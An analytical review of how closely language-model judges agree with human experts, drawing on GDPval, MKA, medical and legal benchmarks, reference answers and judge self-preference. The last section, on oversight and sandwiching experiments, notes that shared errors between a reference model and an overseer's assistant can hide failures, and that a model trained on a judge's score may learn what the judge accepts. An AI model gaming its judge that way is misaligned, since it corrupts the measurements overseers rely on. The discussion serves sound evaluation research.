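An expert in the same occupation then reads the request and any reference files, and compares a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The researchers collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output. Testing one model on the public tasks therefore requires 1,980 comparisons, or more than 2,000 hours of expert time.

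The automated grader is based on GPT-5. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that it also receives a rubric for each task, written by one expert and reviewed by another from the relevant occupation. The grader therefore had expert help in reaching 66 percent agreement.

### Counting a tie as half

Each verdict is 1 if the rater prefers the model's work, 0 if the rater prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A is the grader's, their agreement is the average of

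1 − |H − A|

The same formula measures agreement between two experts. Suppose two experts prefer the human's work, a third declares a tie, and the grader prefers the human's work. The grader's agreement with the three experts is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 83 percent. The three pairs of experts score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which averages 67 percent.

A grader that picks at random and never declares a tie scores 50 percent on average, because it matches the expert's preference half the time and gets half credit when the expert declares a tie. The trained grader scores 65.7 percent and the experts score 70.8, which puts them 15.7 and 20.8 points above chance. The grader's margin over chance is about three quarters of the experts', a wider gap than the paper's description of "within 5%" suggests.

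The earlier formula for expert error gives a similar result. If there were no ties and errors were independent, each expert would be right about 82 percent of the time and the grader about 74 percent.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa is less suitable here because the verdicts have an order. But weighted kappa can give half credit for near misses, as this formula does, and also correct for chance. That correction matters because, for most of the models tested, experts usually preferred the human's work.

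### Always preferring the human's work

A rule that always picks the human's work scores 100 percent minus the model's win rate and half its tie rate. The experts preferred the model's work in 12.5 percent of comparisons for GPT-4o, 29.1 percent for o4-mini, 35.2 percent for o3 and 39.0 percent for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, won or tied 47.6 percent, so the rule scores at least 52.4 percent for it and for the two remaining models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

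If one comparison in ten is a tie, the rule of always picking the human's work averages at least 62 percent agreement over the seven models. The trained grader's lead over this rule is then less than half the experts' lead, and the rule could even beat the grader, since 62 percent is a minimum. The same problem arose with the contracts professors, except that here the easy rule is to pick the human. The researchers could show whether the grader does more than favor the human by publishing its agreement on the comparisons that the model won.

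The 66 percent figure is also weak evidence of how the grader would do on current models. A 2026 poster for *GDPval* reports that the best model by then won or tied about 74 percent of its comparisons, so a grader that always picked the human's work would now do badly. The grader and the experts had agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's.

Experts also disagree about many of the losses. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they judged it better than the human's in 23 percent of ratings, bad or catastrophic in 29 percent, and acceptable but weaker in most of the rest.

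### Where the grader falls short

The agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader often could not grade them, or was unlikely to do so reliably. The grader has no internet access and can run only Python code. It may also display a document in different fonts than its author used, and it has trouble with sounds other than speech, which may be an important part of a film editor's or audio technician's work.

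Patwardhan and colleagues break agreement down by the model under review, but not by occupation or file type. The grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement with each other on work by other companies' models, and agreed with experts less on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The researchers suggest that models favor their own answers. The grader may also share errors with OpenAI's models, since it is based on GPT-5. The researchers still recommend expert grading and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

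### Criteria that state the answer

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, used the same measure of agreement on a different kind of question. Their benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 200 tasks from 83 occupations. Many of the tasks require reading blueprints, maps or medical images. In one, a mapping analyst has to identify a city from an unlabeled map and rank its five best council buildings for rooftop solar panels. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, solving it and writing a rubric. The rubrics average 71 criteria, each either met or not.

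The judge, GPT-6 Luna, can run code and look at rendered pages. It needs both because a picture of a spreadsheet doesn't show the formulas, while code may show a calculated cell as empty. It doesn't get the task's input files, since each criterion states the expected value or property.

Three experts independently graded one model-written work product for each of 50 tasks. When there are only two possible verdicts, the GDPval formula gives the share of verdicts that match. Singh and colleagues gave more weight to more important criteria.

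| | GDPval | MKA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which work product is better? | Does this one meet the criterion? |
| Judge | Trained grader based on GPT-5 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Judge-expert agreement | 65.7% | 96.2% |
| Expert-expert agreement | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Judge's share of the experts' margin over a coin | 75% | 93% |

Agreement among the experts rose from 71 to almost 100 percent because the question changed, and GPT-6 Luna being a newer model cannot explain that rise. Two accountants may reasonably prefer different reports, but they will rarely disagree about whether a report gives the total as $4.2 million. The judge's kappa with the experts, which corrects for chance agreement, was still 0.91.

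The new question removed even more of the disagreement between experts than of the disagreement between the judge and experts. GPT-6 Luna disagrees with an expert on 3.8 percent of criteria, while two experts disagree on 0.2 percent, so the judge is clearly worse than an expert. It passed 7.1 percent of the criteria that most experts failed, sometimes because the right value appeared somewhere even though the model being graded had settled on a different one. It failed 2.1 percent of the criteria that most experts passed, often because it required exact wording.

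These errors matter little for a task's overall score, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' score. They matter more when judging whether a work product meets every criterion. If errors were independent and equally common on all criteria, the judge would get all 71 verdicts right on about 6 percent of tasks. Partly for this reason, Singh and colleagues do not report how often models meet every criterion.

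They also see no sign that GPT-6 Luna favors OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. But Astra could have come last even if Luna scored it too high. Measuring Luna's agreement with experts separately for each model would give better evidence.

### What the criteria leave out

The 99.8 percent measures whether experts apply a finished rubric in the same way, not whether they would have written the same rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own rubrics for the same business questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6. The rank correlation between human and automated scores was only 0.54, which the researchers describe as close to the agreement between human graders. Fixing the criteria in advance hides disagreement about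 what a rubric should contain, because every grader uses the criteria one expert chose.

The MKA study also tested only the more important criteria, which make up about half of the total. Singh and colleagues warn that agreement may differ for minor formatting checks.

A rubric can also miss an error its author did not anticipate. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, reports that in studies by the legal AI company Harvey, invented claims were a major reason experts preferred one thorough answer to another. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's legal benchmark, a model now checks every document for invented claims, and a document with a serious one gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

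GDPval's rubrics may also give little weight to the visual quality that experts notice. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon do GDPval tasks with and without a tool for viewing images. It scored 88.1 percent on the rubrics with the tool and 88.2 percent without it. They conclude that GDPval's source files are mostly readable as text. But when Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to look at its finished pages and correct formatting errors, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and the GPT-5 prompt also contained other advice.

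Model judges do much worse when they have to decide how many points a piece of work deserves. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), GPT-6 Luna's marks for 56 student projects averaged 41 points out of 100 lower than those of teaching assistants, although the two sets of marks correlated at 0.70. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks averaged only 10 points lower. The models did not see a report of what happened when the students' code ran, and teaching assistants may be generous. Still, the same judge that made few errors on MKA would have failed many students whom the assistants passed.

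### Leaderboards graded by models

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a public ranking of models on the 220 GDPval tasks. It doesn't use OpenAI's trained grader. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro was originally the only judge. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that a panel of three models replaced the single judge in June 2026.

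The current panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Only one of them judges each comparison, and Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video. The judge sees two models' work for the same task, in random order and without the models' names, and picks the better one. The results become Elo ratings, which predict how often one model's work will beat another's.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51 percent of comparisons. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three models are effectively tied.

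The margins of error also don't cover mistakes that the judges have in common. The ratings come from a Crowd-BT model, which allows for unreliable judges. If a judge has quality η, the probability that it picks A over B is

η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

With η = 0.9, a model that should win 70 percent of comparisons wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 percent, and Artificial Analysis corrects the ratings for the difference. But it estimates η from the judges' own past verdicts. If all three judges prefer longer reports than experts do, their verdicts will still be consistent with one another, and the correction will not remove the preference.

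The 66 percent agreement from 2025 can't fill this gap because it was measured on a different grader, which compared models' work with humans' work. GDPval-AA compares models with each other and, after an initial round, focuses on pairs of models with similar ratings, which are probably harder to judge.

In its description of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis reports no check of these judges against experts. A partial check is possible because, according to Epoch AI, there is a separate public GDPval leaderboard on which domain experts compare each model's work with a human's. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the two leaderboards rank the models they share, and differences in the tools the models used would complicate one.

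*WorkFactory* (2026) copies the method, using its own judge with a GDPval-AA-style prompt to rate new models. It gives one of them, WorkPilot-27B, a rating of 1612, with a range of 1594 to 1631. The researchers calculated this range by resampling the tasks, so it shows how much the rating depends on which tasks they used, not whether experts agree with the judge.

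## Which properties of a task predict agreement

Model judges have come close to experts on some tasks and done barely better than guessing on others. The table compares judge-expert agreement with expert-expert agreement for thirteen tasks. The years are those of the studies, and some of the judges are older.

| Task | Judge and year | Form of judgment | Judge-expert | Expert-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
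| General chat, MT-Bench | GPT-4, 2023 | Better answer, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Dietetics, Szymanski and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | Better answer | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health, Szymanski and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | Better answer | 60% | 72% |
| Suicide-risk conversations, VERA-MH | GPT-4o, 2026 | Rating on five dimensions | 83% | 83% |
| Health conversations, HealthBench | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Criterion met or not | Macro-F1 0.71 | Macro-F1 0.57–0.73 |
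| German exam answers, Philipp and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | Right or wrong, answer supplied | κ 0.69 | κ 0.71 |
| Discharge summaries, Pakull and colleagues | Open-weight models, 2026 | Better summary | AC1 0.20–0.50 | AC1 0.78 |
| Contract law, Salinas and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick, 2026 | Better answer | Level with the best-matching professor | About 69% |
| Commercial legal work, JUDGMENTBENCH | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Better output | Rank correlation 0.38 | Not measured |
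| Scientific literature, SciArena | o3, 2025 | Better answer | 65% | 82% |
| Proofs with planted errors, Trojan-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 | 0 to 7 points, solution supplied | QWK 0.69 | QWK 0.76 |
| Work products, GDPval | Grader based on GPT-5, 2025 | Better work product | 66% | 71% |
| Work products, MKA | GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | Criterion met or not | 96% | 99.8% |

Agreement figures cannot be compared directly when they use different measures. Gemini 3 Flash matched the physicians' majority on 88 percent of answers, which gives a kappa of 0.69, so that kappa does not show weaker agreement than GPT-4's 85 percent on general chat. Percentages can also differ in meaning, since MT-Bench leaves out ties and GDPval counts them as half a match.

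Comparing the judge with the experts in the same row is safer. In the rows where raters picked the better of two outputs and the result is a percentage, the judge was 4 points above the experts on general chat, 5 below them on GDPval, 11 or 12 below in dietetics and mental health, and 17 below on the scientific literature.

### Agreement varies widely within one field

Those gaps fit the common claim that judges do well on general chat and worse in medicine, law and science, but results also vary widely within medicine. In the medical rows, one judge is nearly level with physicians on exam answers, while judges are far below them on discharge summaries. RAND, a policy research organization, lists misalignment with experts among the weaknesses of model judges, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields.

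The review of 134 healthcare studies by Li and colleagues found the same spread. In the 13 studies it compares on raw agreement, judges matched experts on 66 to 96 percent of items, with a median of 83 percent, close to the figure for general chat. Agreement was lowest for GPT-5.2 when deciding whether a biomedical term was linked to the correct concept, a broader one, a narrower one or an unrelated one. It was highest for a panel of four older, mostly small models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Results also varied between tasks for the same model. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 on the quality of medical images but a correlation of only 0.48 on the safety of counseling replies.

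These ranges come from a small set of studies that probably overstates agreement. Li and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge", so they could have missed studies that call their judge a grader. Researchers whose judge did badly also have less reason to publish the comparison. At least 46 of the 134 papers were preprints, and most of the material was in English. The review gives no pooled figure because the tasks, rubrics and human references differ too much. It is good evidence that agreement varies within medicine, but it does not reliably show how well a typical medical judge does.

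Agreement varies just as much in law. Kappa between open-weight judges and a legal expert went as low as −0.23 on the reasons for human-rights rulings. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a judge and human raters agreed 88.3 percent of the time on questions about statutes, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. Each question had an official answer, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, relied on those answers instead of legal expertise. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled verdicts on answers about the EU AI Act. With a sample of 50, the true disagreement rate could still be about 6 percent, and the reviewer seems to have checked the judge's verdicts instead of grading blind.

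*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a second healthcare review, covers 49 studies and proposes task structure as a better predictor. It found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The order is plausible, but the ranges mix measures. The 0.47 is the intraclass correlation from MedHELM, and the 0.71 appears to be HealthBench's macro-F1. Elsewhere the review gives 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning, which overlaps the ranges for both structured and semi-structured tasks.

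Comparisons inside one study avoid this problem, because the judge, the experts and the measure stay the same while one property changes.

### How far the experts agree

Agreement among experts limits a judge's score but does not determine it. The MT-Bench labelers and the SciArena researchers agreed among themselves about equally often, yet the judges' scores on the two tasks differed by 20 points.

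An ophthalmology study shows the same thing with one panel of judges and one pair of doctors. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected 400 questions from comments on YouTube videos about eye conditions and had four models answer them under four prompts. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 rated the answers, and Llama 3.3 70B broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident then independently rated 640 of the answers by the same criteria. The table gives kappa for each pair of raters.

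| Criterion | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

Kappa between the two doctors, an ophthalmologist and a resident, was 0.09 lower on completeness than on accuracy, while kappa between the judge and the ophthalmologist was 0.35 lower. The doctors' disagreement can therefore explain only a small part of the judge's drop. On accuracy and empathy, the judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. If all three raters' errors were independent, the raw agreement on accuracy would imply that the judge was right about 97 percent of the time, the ophthalmologist 92 percent and the resident 90 percent. But the judge used reference answers that the ophthalmologist had prepared, so their errors were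 probably not independent.

The published agreement rate can also depend on how researchers treat items on which the experts disagree. In *POET* (2026), clinicians and a judge rated from 0 to 3 how closely a suggested eligibility criterion for a clinical trial matched the real one. The researchers kept only the 145 of 200 items that two clinicians had scored the same, and the judge gave the same score as the clinicians on 112 of those (77 percent). On each of the other 55 items, the judge could match at most one of the two clinicians, so its average agreement with a clinician over all 200 items was at most (112 + 27.5) / 200, or about 70 percent. The clinicians agreed with each other on 72.5 percent of the 200 items.

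Merging the four scores into two groups raised agreement from 77 to 88 percent, although neither the judge nor the clinicians changed any scores. *POET* presents this as a sign that models can be reliable proxies for experts under relaxed conditions.

### Accuracy, empathy and completeness

Subjectivity alone doesn't explain why the judge in the ophthalmology study did worse on completeness than on accuracy, because the judge did as well on empathy as on accuracy. The rubric may explain the result for empathy. An answer got the top score if it explicitly acknowledged the patient's feelings, the middle score if it was neutral and respectful, and the lowest if it was dismissive or hostile, so a rater can point to the sentence that decides the score. Judges did much worse on empathy in the study by Genovese and colleagues, though that study also used different judges and answers.

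Completeness was also clearly defined, as how many of the patient's explicit medical questions the answer addressed. But the comments were unedited, and some were long. A rater has to decide what counts as a separate question and whether a partial answer addresses it, and can't point to a specific sentence to show that something is missing.

Kappa was low for completeness because the judge and the ophthalmologist agreed on it less often, not because the scores were uneven. Their raw agreement was 73 percent for completeness and about 90 percent for empathy and accuracy. Chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula, was similar for all three criteria, at 0.53 for completeness, 0.51 for empathy and 0.50 for accuracy.

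Completeness is hard to judge even for a model that otherwise does very well. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgery patients at the Mayo Clinic and a virtual assistant. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received approved clinical guidance and followed a decision tree. It first decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope, and then whether the assistant had answered it properly or, if it was out of scope, properly declined. The judge chose one of four labels for each exchange and matched the physicians' consensus in 93.1 percent of them (κ = 0.852).

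In 50 exchanges, the physicians accepted an answer that the judge failed. The judge marked half of these answers as incomplete or too vague, for example because they left out the timing the patient had asked about. Another ten were generic instructions to call emergency services. This judge was stricter than the physicians about completeness, whereas the ophthalmology judge was more lenient than the senior ophthalmologist. A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge's errors about completeness will be on the safe side.

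Other evidence also suggests that agreement depends on the criterion being judged. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues of answers to community health workers' questions, in which the best judge performed as well as clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), GPT-4o and an Indian model, Sarvam-M, agreed with each other about a health chatbot's answers but differed from human raters, who penalized missing information and subtle errors much more. Those raters were paid annotators, not clinicians, so the result is stronger evidence about what judges overlook than about medical expertise.

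Agreement also seems harder to reach on judgments of risk and usefulness. In one study reviewed by Li and colleagues, agreement on a four-level grade of clinical risk reached a kappa of 0.67. The SciArena voters, who chose the answer more useful for their own research, were even harder to predict.

### Whether the judge knows the answer

The best controlled evidence is about what the judge knows. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a business's first-year accounts. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and found that 15 of the GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with them were wrong or badly reasoned.

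Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, or said they were not sure. The professionals who wrote the finance questions annotated the answers to them. An answer with any wrong part counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14 percent of cases in which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

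Five of the models then acted as judges. They either marked a single answer or picked the correct one from a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer. They judged with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with the expert's. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives kappa with the annotators on the pairs for three of the judges.

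| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

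On questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa with the experts was 0.30 without a reference answer and 0.83 with the expert's answer. Only the reference differed between the two conditions, so the choice of experts or questions cannot explain the gap. Other features that might make these questions harder to grade, such as vague wording, are unlikely to be the main problem, because the expert's answer raised agreement so much.

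Judges did worse when marking single answers, but the pattern was similar. With the expert's answer, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions it had answered incorrectly, and from 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. It is odd that kappa ended up higher on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong. This may be because most models answered the easier questions correctly, which would make most verdicts the same and lower kappa.

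Krumdick and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference answer, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the expert's answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer, which people had confirmed was correct. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with an answer to an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with an expert's answer that the researchers had edited to make it wrong, so a subtly wrong reference is worse than none. Someone setting up a judge could save expert time by checking model-written answers instead of writing new ones, but the answers do need to be checked.

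Part of the improvement may come from the annotators seeing the same expert answer as the judge, as the physicians did in the German exam study. If that answer were wrong, the judge and the experts could make the same mistake and still agree.

The result explains several rows of the opening table. Gemini 3 Flash had the card's answer on the German exam questions, and GPT-6 Luna had criteria that stated the expected values. The SciArena judges had neither an answer nor the passages that the answers cited. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a maternal health assistant, reports that early versions of its judge agreed with experts only 68.3 percent of the time. The developers then gave the judge the retrieved evidence and told it to check claims against that evidence instead of its own knowledge, a change they call critical.

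But a reference answer doesn't always help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. GPT-4o graded the written work using the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave 85 to 90 points to work that the human committee gave 8 to 37. On Trojan-Bench, a marking scheme led some judges to accept false proofs that followed its steps. The ophthalmology judge also had a reference answer when it rated completeness. A reference seems to help most when the judge has to check whether two answers match, and much less when it has to decide how serious a flaw is.

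### Close pairs and lopsided labels

A large difference in quality makes a choice easy for models and humans alike, as the most lopsided pairs on MT-Bench showed. A similar effect appears in *No Free Labels*. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa on questions it had answered correctly was 0.78 for pairs and 0.46 for single answers. Krumdick and colleagues warn against concluding that comparison is the better method, because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from different models, often of very different quality.

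Small alterations to the material reduce agreement. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators. When the researchers altered the concepts, the kappa fell to 0.24. Planting errors in proofs had a similar effect.

Lopsided labels change the agreement statistics even when the judge's behavior stays the same. The study with 80 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 is a mild example. The ophthalmology data provide a more striking one, since the judge marked only 296 of the 6,400 answers as inaccurate. But Bulla and colleagues deliberately included many of these in the comparison with the doctors, so they made up about half of that sample.

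Raw agreement between the judge and the ophthalmologist on this sample was 89.5 percent, with a kappa of 0.79. Suppose they would disagree on 10.5 percent of the answers the judge accepted and the same share of those it rejected. Raw agreement on all 6,400 answers would still be 89.5 percent, but the ophthalmologist would accept about 86 percent of the answers and the judge 95 percent, so chance agreement would be about 0.825. Kappa would then be (0.895 − 0.825) / (1 − 0.825), or about 0.40. On the Landis and Koch scale, the same judge's agreement with the ophthalmologist could be "substantial" in one sample and no better than "fair" in the other.

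Raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy if the judge tends to approve and most of the outputs are good. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* tested 14 models on judging feedback about 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The models recognized more than 96 percent of correct feedback but were bad at catching incorrect feedback. Suppose a judge accepts 96 percent of good outputs and catches 40 percent of bad ones. It will be right about 90 percent of the time if 90 percent of the outputs are good, but only 68 percent of the time if half are good.

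Judges are sometimes too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected 15 percent of the answers that human raters accepted, often because they were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. The HealthBench graders were also too strict. Researchers need to report both how often a judge catches bad outputs and how often it rejects good ones, since a single agreement rate depends on the proportion of good and bad outputs.

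### Judges related to the models they judge

Two models from one company may have learned the same false things. Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that a GPT judge will therefore give high scores to errors that GPT models typically miss. When experts have labeled the same outputs, such an error shows up as a disagreement between judge and expert, unless the expert missed it too. The paper's claim that standard agreement measures cannot distinguish accurate judging from shared error is therefore too strong for studies with expert labels, but it does apply to the 13 of 49 studies in their review that had no human check. Only 2 of the 49 tested whether a judge favored its own outputs.

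*No Free Labels* found that, on average, judges were more likely to accept an incorrect answer if they had written it themselves. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own as the reference, and smaller when it had an expert's answer. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize its own writing, because a model that has learned something false will tend to write it in an answer and then accept it when judging. Some of the apparent favoritism therefore comes from the judge's lack of knowledge.

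The Mayo Clinic study used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the assistant and the judge, yet the judge was not lenient overall. It put the assistant's accuracy at 71.1 percent, compared with the physicians' 72.2 percent. It accepted 35 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered incorrect and rejected 50 of the 928 that they considered correct. The decision tree and the clinical guidance may have prevented some shared errors. But the study did not test an unrelated judge on the same exchanges, so we can't tell whether one would have caught more of the 35.

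The evidence suggests that whether a judge is related to the model it grades matters more for comparing models than for overall agreement. Most judges in the German exam study graded their own answers leniently, which could change a ranking even if those answers made up too little of the test to affect a judge's total agreement much.

### The same judge in law and science

Llama 4 Maverick has judged answers in both law and science, with very different results. In law, it matched the majority of the contracts professors about as often as the best-matching professor did. In science, it matched researchers' votes on SciArena only 57.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

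Expert disagreement cannot explain this contrast, because Maverick did worse where the experts agreed with each other more.

The choice of reference explains very little. The professors' majority was a less noisy target than a single researcher's vote, but using a majority on SciArena would have raised Maverick's agreement only slightly. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, Maverick was right on about 59 percent of the SciArena comparisons and each researcher on 90 percent. A majority of three researchers would then be right on 97 percent, and Maverick would agree with that majority on 0.59 × 0.97 + 0.41 × 0.03, or about 59 percent of comparisons.

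Two other explanations do fit. First, a judge could agree with experts by always picking the model's answer over a professor's, but this rule doesn't work on SciArena. Second, Maverick may have known the answers to more of the law questions, which came from students, than of the SciArena questions, which concerned research. By the reasoning in *No Free Labels*, a judge should do better on the students' questions.

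The professors' comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM could help to separate these explanations, because both answers come from AI systems, so a judge can't match the professors just by preferring the model's answer. If Maverick matched the professors well on those pairs too, knowledge would be the better explanation. Until someone publishes Maverick's agreement rate on those pairs, the contrast weakens the claim by Salinas and colleagues that a separate model judge can reliably extend their evaluation to new models.

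### Judge generation and other confounds

We cannot use the table at the start to separate the effect of the task on agreement from the effect of the judge's age. The low figures for dietetics and mental health come from GPT-4, a 2023 model, making simple choices between two answers. The 96 percent on MKA comes from GPT-6 Luna in 2026, checking detailed criteria. Over those three years judges improved, but researchers also started using narrower criteria and giving judges more of the answer.

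Studies that ran several judges on the same material give mixed evidence about how much the choice of judge affects agreement. With a poor judge, agreement could be low even on the German exam task, but newer judges did not improve agreement overall on the suicide-risk conversations or on SciArena.

*No Free Labels* suggests that newer judges should help most on factual questions that older judges got wrong and that have no reference answer. GPT-4o answered 68 percent of the finance questions correctly. Without a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on those questions and 0.30 on the rest, which gives a weighted average of about 0.63. An otherwise identical judge that could answer 95 percent of the questions would reach about 0.76, still well below the 0.92 that GPT-4o reached with the expert's answer on questions it could already answer. There is less reason to expect better knowledge to close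 the gap on completeness or usefulness, where experts apply different standards.

Other conditions varied along with the task, including how much training the experts received. Some studies compared the judge with an expert consensus and others with single experts, and some dropped items on which the experts disagreed. Li and colleagues found no large study that varied the judge's design while keeping the clinical task fixed.

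An experiment to test which task properties predict agreement could use 200 questions in each of four fields, such as cardiology, contract law, accounting and molecular biology. Several models would answer every question, and the researchers would choose some pairs of answers of similar quality and some of very different quality. At least three experts per field would judge every pair independently, some by choosing the better answer and others by checking specific criteria. Model judges from several generations and companies would answer each question themselves, then do the same judging tasks with and without an expert's answer. The researchers would then leave out one expert at a time and compare that expert and each model judge with the remaining experts.

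Most of these variations require no extra expert time. Adding a judge or removing the reference answer only requires rerunning a model on outputs that the experts have already judged. Experts must repeat their work only when the form of judgment changes. With three experts for each form, the design needs 4,800 expert judgments. At five minutes each, about what attorneys needed to score a legal output, that is 400 hours, less than the 469 hours that scientists spent rating peer reviews. With 200 questions per field, the margin of error on 80 percent agreement would be about 5.5 points, small enough to detect gaps like the one on SciArena but not the one on GDPval.

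Krumdick and colleagues have released their questions, expert answers and verdicts, so anyone could run a current model on them and measure how much of GPT-4o's difficulty was due to its age.

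## Using a model's verdicts as the expert reference in oversight experiments

Oversight experiments compare ways of supervising a model by how often the overseers reach the right verdict. When another model decides which verdicts are right, mistakes unrelated to the overseers' own make a good method look less useful than it is, but if the overseers' AI assistant makes the same mistakes as the reference model, even a useless method can appear to work. Researchers often check whether a judge repeats its verdicts or agrees with other judges, but neither check can rule out shared mistakes.

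### A sandwiching experiment with a model as the expert

In Zhou and colleagues' sandwiching experiment on website specifications, Qwen3-235B took the expert's role. Models also wrote the target specifications and the checklists of requirements that Qwen used. The researchers' method asks the user simple questions about one part of the site at a time. With GPT-5 as the drafter, this method satisfied 67 percent of the requirements, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary conversation with the user.

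To validate the judge, the researchers compared Qwen3-235B with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 80 evaluation tasks and found agreement of 0.87 to 0.90 between pairs of models. Human annotators also reviewed the checklists and considered only 0.5 percent of the items unreasonable. Neither check compares Qwen's verdicts with a person's verdicts on the same drafts. The researchers tested the simulated user more directly. On 272 sample replies, human annotators agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 68 percent of the time.

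The finished websites are the best evidence that the method works. Claude Opus 4.5 both built the sites from the specifications and judged them, giving the method 66 percent and the baseline 34 percent. Among the sites that ran successfully, people also rated the method's sites higher.

Zhou and colleagues also used the checklist score as part of the reward for training a model to ask better questions. With GPT-5 as the drafter, training on the simulated user's reactions alone raised the score from 61.6 to 62.9 percent. Adding rewards from model judges raised it to 65.9 percent. Because the checklist score was both a training target and the measure of success, some of the extra three points could come from the model learning what a judge accepts.

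A model also supplied much of the reference in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges for self-improving agents. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39. The paper's agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. Every agent and judge came from one model family, so errors they shared could raise agreement undetected. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses.

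### What a wrong reference does to the measured gain

Suppose overseers answer yes-or-no questions and the reference is right 85 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the formula for a judge's agreement with a fallible expert applies here too, and an overseer with accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

0.85a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.7a

A true rise from 60 to 80 percent then looks like a rise from 57 to 71 percent. The measured gain is 14 points instead of 20, but the direction is correct. A researcher who knows that the reference is right 85 percent of the time can also recover the true figures, since (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.80.

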